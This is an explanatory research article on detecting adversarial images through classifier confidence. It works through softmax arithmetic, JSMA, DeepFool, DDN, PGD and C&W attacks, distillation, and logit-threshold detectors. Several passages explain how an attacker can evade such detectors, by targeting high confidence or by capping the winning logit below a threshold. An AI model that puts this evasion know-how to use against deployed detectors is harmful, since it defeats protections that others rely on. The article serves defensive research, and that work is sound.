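# Does confidence-based detection of adversarial examples survive early-stopping and confidence-targeting attacks?

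## What is confidence-based detection, and why was it doubted?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, though a person would see little wrong with it. Some researchers try to build classifiers that label such images correctly. Others expect the classifier to mislabel them and try to detect them, so that the system can decline to answer.

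Confidence-based detection is about the simplest way to try to recognize adversarial examples. The classifier assigns a probability to its answer, and the detector rejects the image if that probability is unusually low. This requires only a threshold, with no second network, retraining or stock of known attacks to learn from. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving detectors from one network to another, still gives this probability as its example of a confidence-based approach.

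Confidence-based detection has a poor reputation. *AEGIS* (2026), in a review of earlier work, makes the usual criticism that early detectors relied on attacks lowering confidence, when an attacker can keep confidence high and still cause the error. This criticism concerns only one kind of attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a survey of attacks and defences, had raised three doubts about the method, each with a different cause.

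### From raw scores to confidence

Take a classifier with only three classes: cat, dog and fox. For a photograph of a cat, the network's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Say the logits are 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and it means little on its own. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

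p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

e^4 is about 54.6, e^1 is about 2.7 and e^0 is exactly 1, for a total of 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives the cat 93.6%, the dog 4.7% and the fox 1.7%. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, 93.6%. The margin is the winning logit minus the runner-up's, here 3. Confidence tends to rise with the margin because the ratio between the top two probabilities is e raised to the margin, so a margin of 3 makes the cat about twenty times as probable as the dog.

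Once the largest logit exceeds every other by about 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds its softmax probability to exactly 1, so a lead of 40 produces the same value. Citing such properties, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) argued in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that softmax output is a poor indicator of an adversarial example's strength and that existing attacks can easily trick it. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes the same defect as a lack of sensitivity to increases in the largest logit. For a detector that rejects low-confidence inputs, the defect matters only far above the threshold, where all inputs appear equally legitimate.

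### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

Suppose now that the attacker takes the cat photograph, in greyscale with pixel values between 0 and 1, raises one pixel by 0.03 and lowers another by 0.04. (Two such small changes would seldom be enough on a real photograph.) Researchers measure the size of a change in three main ways:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares. Here it is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
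- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. Here it is 0.04.

Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure. Changing one pixel from black to white is tiny in L0 but as large as possible in L-infinity, while the reverse is true of a faint haze over the whole picture.

Suppose the change moves the logits to 2.0 for cat, 2.1 for dog and 0 for fox. The label flips to dog, but by a margin of only 0.1. An early-stopping attack ends there, because it stops at the first input it finds that the classifier mislabels as intended. A more ambitious attacker keeps changing the picture until dog leads by as much as cat originally did.

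| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Label | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | cat | 93.6% | 3 |
| Attack stopped at the flip | 2.0, 2.1, 0 | 44.6%, 49.3%, 6.0% | dog | 49.3% | 0.1 |
| Attack continued | 1, 4, 0 | 4.7%, 93.6%, 1.7% | dog | 93.6% | 3 |

What "as intended" means depends on the attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label the attacker chose. For example, if the attacker wants an image of a cat to be classified as a dog, classifying it as a fox does not count.

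We also need to specify what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge, or oblivious, adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. A second adversary knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge adversary, which most later papers call adaptive, knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool both it and the classifier.

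An attacker who has the classifier and has guessed that the defense is a confidence threshold knows almost as much as one who knows the whole defense. The detector has no weights of its own and uses only the confidence that the classifier already produces. The attacker is therefore missing only the threshold's value, and can allow for that by aiming for high confidence.

A detector should at least catch attacks from an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know about it, but this is weak evidence that it will catch those from an adaptive attacker, who does. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that, in the field's experience, detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones, so a claim for a detector needs both kinds of test.

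### The detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel

The method under doubt comes from *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a short paper that presents three detectors. The main one looks for unusual patterns in the pixels. Another reconstructs the image and measures the error. The third, the softmax detector, is in an appendix and has two versions.

One version rejects an image when the classifier's confidence, meaning its maximum softmax probability, is low. The other measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the full list of class probabilities p from the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. It rejects an image when the divergence is low, because a classifier that spreads its probability almost evenly does not strongly favor any class.

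The second score is a familiar quantity in disguise. Write out the definition and use the fact that the probabilities sum to one:

KL(p‖u) = Σ p_i ln(p_i ÷ 1/K) = Σ p_i ln p_i + ln K = ln K − H(p)

The entropy H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i is the standard measure of how spread out the distribution is. For a given classifier ln K is constant, so rejecting images with low KL divergence is the same as rejecting images with high entropy. In the three-class example, ln K is 1.10. The clean cat has an entropy of 0.27 and a divergence of 0.82, while the attack that stopped at the flip has an entropy of 0.88 and a divergence of 0.22. Either score separates these two images easily, but neither can separate the clean cat from the attack that continued, because their class probabilities are the same three numbers in a different order.

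The two scores can rank images differently. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same maximum as 50%, 25% and 25%, but the divergence is 0.41 for the first set and 0.06 for the second. An image caught between exactly two classes therefore gets a less suspicious score from the entropy version than from confidence alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried both scores on a related problem and found the results highly correlated, so the difference may be small in practice.

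Hendrycks and Gimpel argue briefly that some attacks stop changing the image when the probability of the predicted class is around 50%. Clean images tend to score higher than that on many tasks, so a threshold can detect the attacked ones. The three-class example fits this argument, since the attack stops at 49.3% and the clean photograph scores 93.6%. The 50% figure probably reflects how they made their own adversarial images. In their experiments on the pixel-pattern detector, they kept an attacked image only if its target class had passed 50%.

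The argument is sound for where certain attacks stop, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples in general have low confidence. The evidence is also thin. The paper gives detection scores for the other two detectors but not for this one. In the only softmax experiment in the appendix, the two researchers attack their own detector and evade it, but they have to change the image more to do so.

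### Where the idea came from, and how to score a detector

The detector borrows from the two researchers' work on a problem that involves no attacker. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether the maximum softmax probability could be used to flag a classifier's ordinary mistakes and inputs of a kind absent from its training data, such as a landscape shown to a classifier of handwritten digits.

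A confidence-based detector rejects images whose confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold can catch more adversarial images, but it can also reject more clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images (or mistakes, or foreign inputs) that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it rejects. Suppose three clean images have confidences of 94%, 88% and 60%, and two adversarial images have confidences of 49% and 70%. A threshold of 55% catches one adversarial image and rejects no clean images, while a threshold of 75% catches both adversarial images but also rejects one of the three clean images.

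AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. With three clean and two adversarial images, there are six pairs. The attack at 49% confidence scores below all three clean images, and the attack at 70% scores below two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

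A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at low false positive rates. Suppose a tenth of all clean images are naturally hard and get lower confidence than any adversarial image, while the rest get higher confidence than any. The AUROC is 90%, but a threshold that rejects only 1% of clean images catches no attacks, because the hard clean images have the lowest confidence. For this sort of reason, Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Low false positive rates matter even more when attacks are rare. If ten images in ten thousand are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false positive rate rejects about 500 clean images to catch at most ten adversarial ones.

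Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the baseline detected ordinary mistakes well, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). It did similarly well on foreign inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) reported beating the baseline by a large margin on foreign inputs after rescaling the logits and adding a small change to the input, though their method still relied on the softmax score.

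People who quote these results often omit the paper's warning that softmax probability is a poor direct measure of confidence. The classifiers' mean confidence on their wrong answers was 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. The digit classifier's mean confidence on pure random noise was 91%, and the detector still reached an AUROC of 90% on it because real digits scored even higher. The paper attributes these high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small addition to a logit into a large change in probability. Comparing scores still works because wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

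That tendency is good enough for detecting accidental errors, because nobody chose their confidence. But an attacker can search many wrong answers for the same image and submit one whose confidence suits the attack. The average confidence of accidental errors is a poor guide to the confidence of an error chosen this way.

### The doubts of 2019

Wiyatno and colleagues gave the softmax detector two paragraphs in their survey, and their doubts take up the second.

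Wiyatno and colleagues first objected that the method seemed applicable only to attacks that stop as soon as an input becomes adversarial. Their example was JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a few influential pixels at a time until the label flips. They expected the detector to work against such attacks, because the classifier may well have low confidence in an image that has barely crossed into the wrong class, but they considered this case too narrow. Their wording is cautious ("seems", "may be"), and they cite no measurement of the classifier's confidence when such an attack stops. Some attacks that stop early can still get past a confidence threshold, so it remains to be shown how low confidence falls at the first adversarial point, and how reliably.

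Other attacks let the attacker choose how confident the model will be in the wrong class. The standard one, Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, looks for the smallest change that makes the wrong class win by a margin set in advance, called kappa. With kappa at 0, the attack only has to flip the class, and the result resembles the second row of the table. With kappa at 3, the result resembles the third row, where the model is as confident in "dog" as it was in "cat". Wiyatno and colleagues wrote that it was not clear whether the detector would work against such attacks.

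That is a mild statement, given that the same section of the survey opens by declaring all of Hendrycks and Gimpel's detectors vulnerable to attacks designed to circumvent them. The published record partly explains the hesitation. The ten detectors Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 included Hendrycks and Gimpel's pixel-pattern detector but not their softmax detector. About confidence, they only remarked, in a passage on another defence, that an adversary can easily control it. The doubt also applies to attackers who don't know about the threshold. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that raising the confidence of their examples increased the rate at which these also fooled a separately trained copy of a detector from 84% to 98%, with 28% more distortion. An attacker might therefore choose a high kappa for other reasons and evade a confidence threshold without intending to. How much more must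 an input be changed to produce a high-confidence wrong answer, and is the extra change ever large enough to protect anyone?

The remaining doubt is about scale. ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, has a thousand classes in its usual form, and Wiyatno and colleagues observed that softmax confidence is usually lower on it because the probability is spread over so many classes. They said that evaluation on ImageNet models was needed and still incomplete. If the three-class example had seven more classes, each with a logit of 0, the clean cat's confidence would drop from 93.6% to 83.6%, even though its original logits stayed the same. If confidence on clean images falls far enough, a threshold that catches attacks will also reject too many clean images.

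The 2016 softmax experiment used ten classes and the baseline's image tests used at most a hundred, so neither shows whether detection works with a thousand. The baseline's scores fell from 97% to 93% to 87%, but more classes can't be the whole explanation, because the score also dropped between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten. Hendrycks and Gimpel linked the decline to the classifiers' error rates. Extra classes can take probability from adversarial images as well as clean ones, and a detector can still work when confidence on clean images is low, provided it is even lower on attacked images. Only tests on ImageNet models can show whether that gap is large enough with a thousand classes at an acceptable false positive rate.

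## How confident is the classifier when an attack stops at the first adversarial point?

Wiyatno and colleagues expected low confidence whenever an attack stops as soon as the predicted label flips, and gave JSMA as an example. But JSMA checks the label only after each change to the image, so it usually stops some way past the boundary between two classes. If the last change was large, the wrong class may already have a high probability when it first becomes the top prediction. The confidence at the stopping point therefore depends on how far the last step moves the image and on how large the classifier's logits are.

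### How JSMA changes an image

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced JSMA and tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits. The input is an image of 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The attacker picks a wrong class, the target, and runs a loop:

1. Compute how much each logit would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian.
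2. Use the derivatives to score every pair of pixels. The scores make up the saliency map.
3. Turn the best pair fully white and remove both pixels from the search.
4. Run the classifier on the new image. Stop if it gives the target label, if the allowance of changed pixels has run out or if no pixels remain. Otherwise go back to step 1.

For a pair of pixels p and q and a target class t, the score uses two sums:

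α = Σ_{i∈{p,q}} ∂z_t/∂x_i

β = Σ_{i∈{p,q}} Σ_{j≠t} ∂z_j/∂x_i

α estimates how much the target's logit would rise if the pair of pixels were brightened, and β estimates how much the sum of all the other logits would rise. JSMA picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α above zero and β below zero.

The attack works with pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target's logit by 4 but also raises the others by 0.2, while brightening another lowers the target's by 1 and the others by 6. The first pixel fails because it raises the others, and the second fails because it lowers the target. Together they raise the target by 3 and lower the others by 5.8, so the pair passes with a score of 3 × 5.8 = 17.4.

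JSMA also has a darkening version, but Papernot and colleagues found that brightening succeeded more often. On the MNIST test set, brightening reached the chosen target in 97.05% of attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.03% of the pixels on average, which is about 32 pixels, or sixteen iterations of two pixels each. The search never undoes or reduces an earlier change, so the last pair's effect on the logits remains in the finished image.

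No step in this loop aims for a particular confidence, so the final probability is a by-product of the search. The score also doesn't single out the target's strongest rival, because β adds up all the other classes. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, give the example of an image to which the classifier assigns probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and zero for every remaining class. To move the second class into first place, an attacker should lower the class at 50%, but JSMA gives just as much weight to lowering classes that are already at zero. Combey and colleagues also point out that a pair can meet JSMA's conditions without raising the target's probability. They fix this by weighting each rival class by its current probability.

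### From margin to confidence

The margin at the stopping point doesn't fix the confidence exactly, but it confines it to a range. Call the margin m and the number of classes K. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winner's term gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 losing classes and each gap is the winner's logit minus that class's logit. The runner-up's gap is m, so it contributes e^(−m). Every other class has a gap of at least m and contributes somewhere between nothing and e^(−m). The two extremes give the limits:

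1 / (1 + (K−1)e^(−m)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Confidence is near the upper limit when two classes hold almost all the probability, and it falls to the lower limit when all the classes other than the top one are equally probable. At a margin of zero, the upper limit is 1/2 for any number of classes, so an attack that stopped exactly on the boundary would leave a confidence of 50% or less.

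| Margin | Lowest confidence, ten classes | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The limits also give the overshoot an attack needs to pass a given threshold. With ten classes, a wrong answer needs a margin of at least 2.2 to reach 90% confidence, and a margin of 4.4 guarantees it. These margins aren't large, given that the cat photograph in the three-class example started with a margin of 3.

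### How far the last step goes

The target class's probability changes fastest near the decision boundary, where these attacks stop. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tracked the target's logit along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, the logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns this into an S-shaped probability curve that stays close to zero for most of the way, rises sharply around the boundary and then levels off close to one.

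Papernot and colleagues give an extreme case in the toy network they use to explain JSMA. They trained this network, which has two inputs and one output, to compute a logical AND. Raising one input from 0.37 to 0.43 moves the output from 0.11 to 0.95. An attack that took steps of that size would skip the uncertain region.

Whether JSMA jumps over the low-confidence region on a real classifier depends on how much changing one pair of pixels shifts the margin. Suppose the target class's logit starts 10 below the right class's and each pair closes the gap by 1.2. After eight pairs the target is still 0.4 behind. The ninth puts it 0.8 ahead, and the attack stops with a confidence of at most 69%. Under these assumptions the final margin can never exceed the 1.2 gained in a single step, which caps the confidence at 77%. The survey's intuition holds for a network like this one.

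Multiplying every logit of the same network by 100 leaves its labels unchanged, because the logits keep their order. JSMA also picks the same pixels, because every pair's score grows by the same factor. But the target's logit now starts 1,000 below the correct class's and gains 120 on it with each pair. It is 40 behind after eight pairs and 80 ahead after nine, so the classifier goes from nearly certain of the right answer to nearly certain of the wrong one in a single step. No image along the way has low confidence, even though the attack stops as early as possible.

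So "early-stopping" describes when the attack's loop ends, and this says nothing about confidence until one knows the step size in logits.

### Attacks that settle close to the boundary

Some attacks use much finer steps than JSMA because they aim to find the smallest possible change. One is DeepFool, an untargeted attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed to measure how easily a classifier can be fooled. It treats the network as linear around the current image, so that the boundaries between classes are flat, and works out which boundary is nearest. It then moves the image straight to that boundary. Because real boundaries curve, it repeats the calculation from the new position until the label changes.

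The linear case shows how little DeepFool overshoots. Take two classes and let f(x) = w·x + b be the right class's lead over the wrong one. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

and adding it brings the lead to exactly zero. Since an image on the boundary hasn't flipped yet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02. The lead becomes f(x) − 1.02 f(x) = −0.02 f(x), so the wrong class finishes ahead by 2% of the lead that the right class began with. A starting lead of 10 gives a final margin of 0.2 and a confidence of 55%.

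That 2% is a share of the starting lead, so large logits can make the classifier confident at DeepFool's final point too. If the starting lead is 1,000, the final margin is 20 and the classifier is almost certain of the wrong answer.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), that approaches the boundary differently. DDN keeps the changed image on a sphere around the original and adjusts the sphere's radius. Each iteration first takes a small step in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. The radius then grows by a factor of 1 + γ if the current image is still classified correctly, or shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ if it fools the classifier, and the attack moves the image onto the new sphere. Growing and then shrinking multiplies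 the radius by 1 − γ², slightly less than one, so the image crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller adjustments. DDN returns the adversarial image with the smallest change it has found.

DDN keeps searching after it reaches the first adversarial point, moving past it and then back, for as many iterations as the attacker allows. It should still finish with a small margin, because the smallest change that fools the classifier lies at the boundary. JSMA stops at the first adversarial point, but it may have overshot the boundary by a whole pair of pixels. The survey's objection would be more accurate if it referred to attacks that end near the boundary, whenever they stop.

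Practical limits keep attacks from ending exactly on the boundary. A saved image has only 256 brightness levels per pixel, and rounding to the nearest level can alter a very small change. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding affected their minimum-distance attacks, and they repaired the affected images by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Rony and colleagues suggest rounding during the search instead.

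### What JSMA leaves behind on real networks

A year before they co-wrote the survey, Wiyatno and Xu measured something close to the missing quantity in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018). They ran several versions of JSMA against classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10, attacking every correctly classified test image with no limit on the number of steps. For targeted attacks, they counted only the wrong class that was quickest to reach. They then recorded the average entropy of the classifier's probabilities on the finished adversarial images.

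The versions marked F compute the saliency map from derivatives of the probabilities, and those marked Z use derivatives of the logits. A plus sign means the attack brightens pixels. The original JSMA used logits, but its inventors told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to probabilities when attacking one particular defense, so results reported for "JSMA" may come from either version.

The most complete results are for distilled networks, which are trained on another network's probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how soft those probabilities are. At temperature 1, distillation produces an ordinary copy, and Wiyatno and Xu found that attacks on these copies had similar results to attacks on the original networks. The table gives the average entropy after each attack. For comparison, an even tie between two classes has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and a uniform spread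 over ten classes has ln 10, or 2.30.

| Attack and network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA+F, temperature 1 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| JSMA+Z, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| JSMA+Z, temperature 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Entropy limits how high the confidence can be. For a given confidence, entropy is highest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes, so an average entropy of 0.79 means the average confidence is at most about 84%. For average entropies of 1.09 and 1.28, the limits are about 76% and 70%. On ordinary networks, then, the classifier is, on average, unsure of its answer when JSMA stops.

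The attacks that only lower the correct class's score, without promoting a particular wrong class, left the classifier even more uncertain. Their logit-based versions gave entropies of 1.14 to 1.20 on MNIST and 1.61 on CIFAR-10. This is probably because the probability taken from the correct class isn't directed to any one class, so it spreads out more.

If overshoot explains these values, smaller steps should leave the classifier less certain. Papernot and colleagues did remark that larger changes in brightness led to more confident misclassification, but Wiyatno and Xu's results fit this pattern only on MNIST. At each step, their Maximal JSMA chooses which class to work on and whether to brighten or darken. With full-size changes on ordinary, undistilled networks, it left entropies of 0.62 on MNIST, 1.02 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.12 on CIFAR-10. With steps a tenth as large, entropy rose to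 0.85 on MNIST but fell to 0.98 and 1.08 on the other two. The run with small steps also limited the change to any pixel to 0.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate step size. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which the margin alone doesn't determine. Still, step size in pixels is evidently not the only factor.

More seriously, Wiyatno and Xu report no entropy for the clean images, so nobody can work out a detection rate or an AUROC from their results. The MNIST network was right 99.4% of the time and probably had very low entropy on most clean digits, so an entropy of 0.79 would stand out. The CIFAR-10 network was right only 83.2% of the time and presumably had high entropy on many clean photographs too, so its higher figure of 1.28 need not mean easier detection. Averages also hide the individual images that overshot far enough to pass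 a threshold.

All these networks were small even for 2018 and had ten classes. The limits on confidence hold for any softmax classifier, but how much one step changes the logits varies between networks. Anyone who wants to use low confidence to detect attacks on a current model has to measure that change on the model itself.

### What distillation does to the stopping point

At temperature 100, the procedure becomes defensive distillation, a defense meant to stop attacks like JSMA. During training, the network divides its logits by 100 before applying the softmax, so it has to learn logits about 100 times as large to give the right class a probability near one. After training, the temperature goes back to 1, but the logits stay large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the ten logits on MNIST summed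 to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

This is nearly the thought experiment of multiplying every logit by 100, carried out on real networks. The logit-based attacks still succeeded on 95.6% to 100% of images, but the average entropy of the resulting predictions fell to between 0.01 and 0.05. An average entropy of 0.05 implies an average confidence of at least 96%. Confidence in the wrong answers rose even though JSMA+Z ran the same loop with the same stopping rule and changed fewer pixels, an average of 37 on the distilled MNIST network compared with 52 on the ordinary copy.

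The made-up numbers from before predict the measured entropy fairly well. Suppose changing a pair of pixels shifts the logit margin by 120, and the overshoot is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 120. Fewer than 2% of the finished images then have a margin below 2.2, the minimum for 90% confidence. With two classes, the average entropy is about 0.014, and Wiyatno and Xu measured 0.01 to 0.02 on MNIST. The match is partly luck, since both the starting lead and the step were invented, but the calculation shows that the measured entropy is tiny but not zero because only a few attacks happen to stop right beside the boundary.

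The probability-based attacks mostly failed on the distilled networks, with success rates of 0.1% on MNIST and at most 5% on CIFAR-10. When one logit exceeds the others by hundreds, the softmax derivatives are practically zero, so the saliency map contains almost no information. The rare successes on MNIST needed only two or three changed pixels on average, presumably because those images were already close to a decision boundary. The resulting wrong predictions were still nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.00 to two decimal places.

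Carlini and Wagner had reported that the logit-based JSMA also fails on distilled networks, but Wiyatno and Xu note that their own results contradict this. If distillation only multiplied the logits, it shouldn't affect the logit-based version's choice of pixels, which favors Wiyatno and Xu. But their test was also easier, because they set no limit on changed pixels and counted only the easiest target, while Carlini and Wagner describe a version that stops after 112 changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner did succeed when they used a simpler score and computed probabilities after dividing the logits by the temperature. That attack hit its target on 96.4% of images with about 36 changed pixels.

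Distillation was meant to make attacks harder, but it made the adversarial images look more legitimate to a confidence detector. A 90% threshold, sensible on the ordinary network, would miss nearly all of them. The two kinds of image may still be separable, because distillation enlarges the margins of clean images too. A detector that compares logit margins could distinguish a clean digit that leads by 1,000 from an adversarial one that leads by 80, even though the softmax rounds both to a probability of 1. Wiyatno and Xu didn't test such a detector.

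### Low confidence after DDN, high confidence after PGD

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, measured the margin between the top two logits, which they call "prediction confidence". They compared 500 clean images with adversarial ones made by several attacks. DDN left small margins, distinct from those of clean images, while projected gradient descent (PGD) left large ones. They plot the comparison but don't give averages or name the dataset. Their detection experiments use ImageNet with a ResNet34 network, and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, with a VGG16 network.

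The contrast follows from each attack's objective. DDN searches for the smallest change that produces an error. PGD makes the classifier's error as large as possible within a fixed limit, which in these experiments is a change of at most 0.03 per pixel value. This objective does not keep it near the boundary after it crosses, and every further step tends to widen the wrong class's lead.

Chen and colleagues conclude that confidence rises with the strength of the change to the image. That fits DDN and PGD but not JSMA. On the plainly distilled MNIST network, JSMA+F turned about 18 pixels fully white, a Euclidean change of 3.23, and the classifier's confidence was still low. A large change leads to high confidence when the attacker uses it to widen the margin.

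They also trained a small network to separate clean ImageNet images from adversarial ones using only the classifier's logits. It was right 75.75% of the time on DDN and 60.61% on the C&W attack, which they had set to require a margin of 1. A detector that also used the pixels and the gradient of a confidence measure reached 91.47% and 96.05%. DDN was supposed to be the favorable case, because it produces low confidence and doesn't try to hide it, but the logits-only detector was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

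## When does stopping early help the attacker?

Chen and colleagues found that DDN leaves the classifier with low confidence, but they also describe DDN and EAD, another attack that needs only slight changes, as hard for existing detectors to catch. Both can be true because detectors measure different things. A confidence detector rejects images on which the classifier's confidence is too low, so it should easily catch an attack that ends near the boundary. Many other detectors reject an image when something about it is too extreme, such as a huge logit or an unfamiliar pattern of activity inside the network, and an attack that stops early has had little chance to produce anything extreme.

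Stopping early helps the attacker against a detector that flags excessively high confidence, but hurts the attacker against one that flags low confidence. How much it hurts depends on how often the classifier is also unsure of clean images.

### How clean images score

Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 clean images, and a detector rejects everything below 60% confidence. All the numbers here are invented.

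| Confidence | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 5 | 120 |
| 40% to 60% | 15 | 160 |
| 60% to 80% | 30 | 200 |
| 80% to 95% | 100 | 220 |
| Above 95% | 850 | 300 |
| Rejected | 20 (2%) | 280 (28%) |

Suppose also that an early-stopping attack always ends between 40% and 60% confidence. The detector then catches every attack on both classifiers, but it also rejects 2% of A's clean images and 28% of B's. To reject only 2% of B's clean images, the detector needs a threshold below 40%, and at that threshold it catches none of the attacks.

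The classifier mislabels some of the low-confidence clean images. Say A mislabels 10 images, 7 of them below the threshold, and B mislabels 200, 130 of them below it. B's detector then withholds 150 correct answers and 130 wrong ones, which raises B's accuracy from 80% on all images to 90% on those it still answers. B's users may welcome that, but the false positive rate counts all 280 withheld images because none of them was attacked. Testing the same detector only on images that B classifies correctly would give a false positive rate of 19% instead of 28%.

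*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) found a similar overlap with a detector that compares the classifier's internal activity with what is normal for each class. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 15.92% of naturally mislabelled images at a setting that flagged 8.45% of all clean images, and 19.27% at a setting that flagged 12.16% of all clean images. The paper also tested an earlier version of the detector against FGSM, an attack that shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error. Leaving out the mislabelled test images raised the AUROC from 87.6% to 91.6%, so natural errors accounted for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score.

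### Attacks that go too far

If an attacker keeps optimizing after the label flips, the softmax confidence soon rounds to 100%, while the winning logit can keep growing. Ozbulak and colleagues started from a photograph that a ResNet-50 network labelled "arctic fox" with 99% confidence, and made three versions that it labelled "radio". The "radio" logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, but the confidence was 100% each time. A confidence threshold accepts all three versions, even though no genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 on this network, or above about 23 for "radio".

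*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* turns this observation into a detector. For each class, it takes the winning logits of the correctly classified training images and finds the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which enclose the middle half. It then rejects an image whose winning logit exceeds

T = Q3 + k(Q3 − Q1)

The difference Q3 − Q1 is the interquartile range. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a few odd images barely affect it. If the middle half of the "dog" logits lies between 3 and 5, and k is 3, the threshold is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11.

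This detector rejects very few clean images. Across five combinations of dataset and network, setting k to 1.5 rejected between 0.1% and 1.7% of them, and setting k to 3 rejected at most 0.07%. Values between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network, rejected none, partly because the researchers chose each value as the smallest that rejected no clean images in the training and test sets.

The paper gives the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected as 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10 and, for three ImageNet networks, 75% (VGG-16), 79% (ResNet-50) and 89% (Inception-v3). But the formula behind these figures measures a range of logits. For each class, the researchers used two attacks to make 500 adversarial images and took the highest logit L that any of them reached. They then computed (L − T)/L, where T is the detection threshold, and averaged it over the classes. If the threshold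 is 11 and one attack reaches 110, the result is 90%, even if every other attack on that class ends below 11 and goes undetected. The formula gives a detection rate only if the attacks' logits are spread evenly from 0 to L. The figures are higher on ImageNet largely because attacks there could reach much larger logits, about 200 times the MNIST limit.

An attack that stops early ends near the bottom of that range. In the three-class example, stopping as soon as the label flips leaves "dog" with a winning logit of 2.1, far below a threshold of 11. If the attack continues until "dog" is as probable as "cat" was originally, the logit is still only 4. The researchers concede that an attacker who knows about the threshold can cap the logit while making the image. An early-stopping attacker will usually stay under that cap without knowing about the threshold. The researchers propose the method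 only as a first line of defense that takes little computation, and their evidence for that narrower claim is good.

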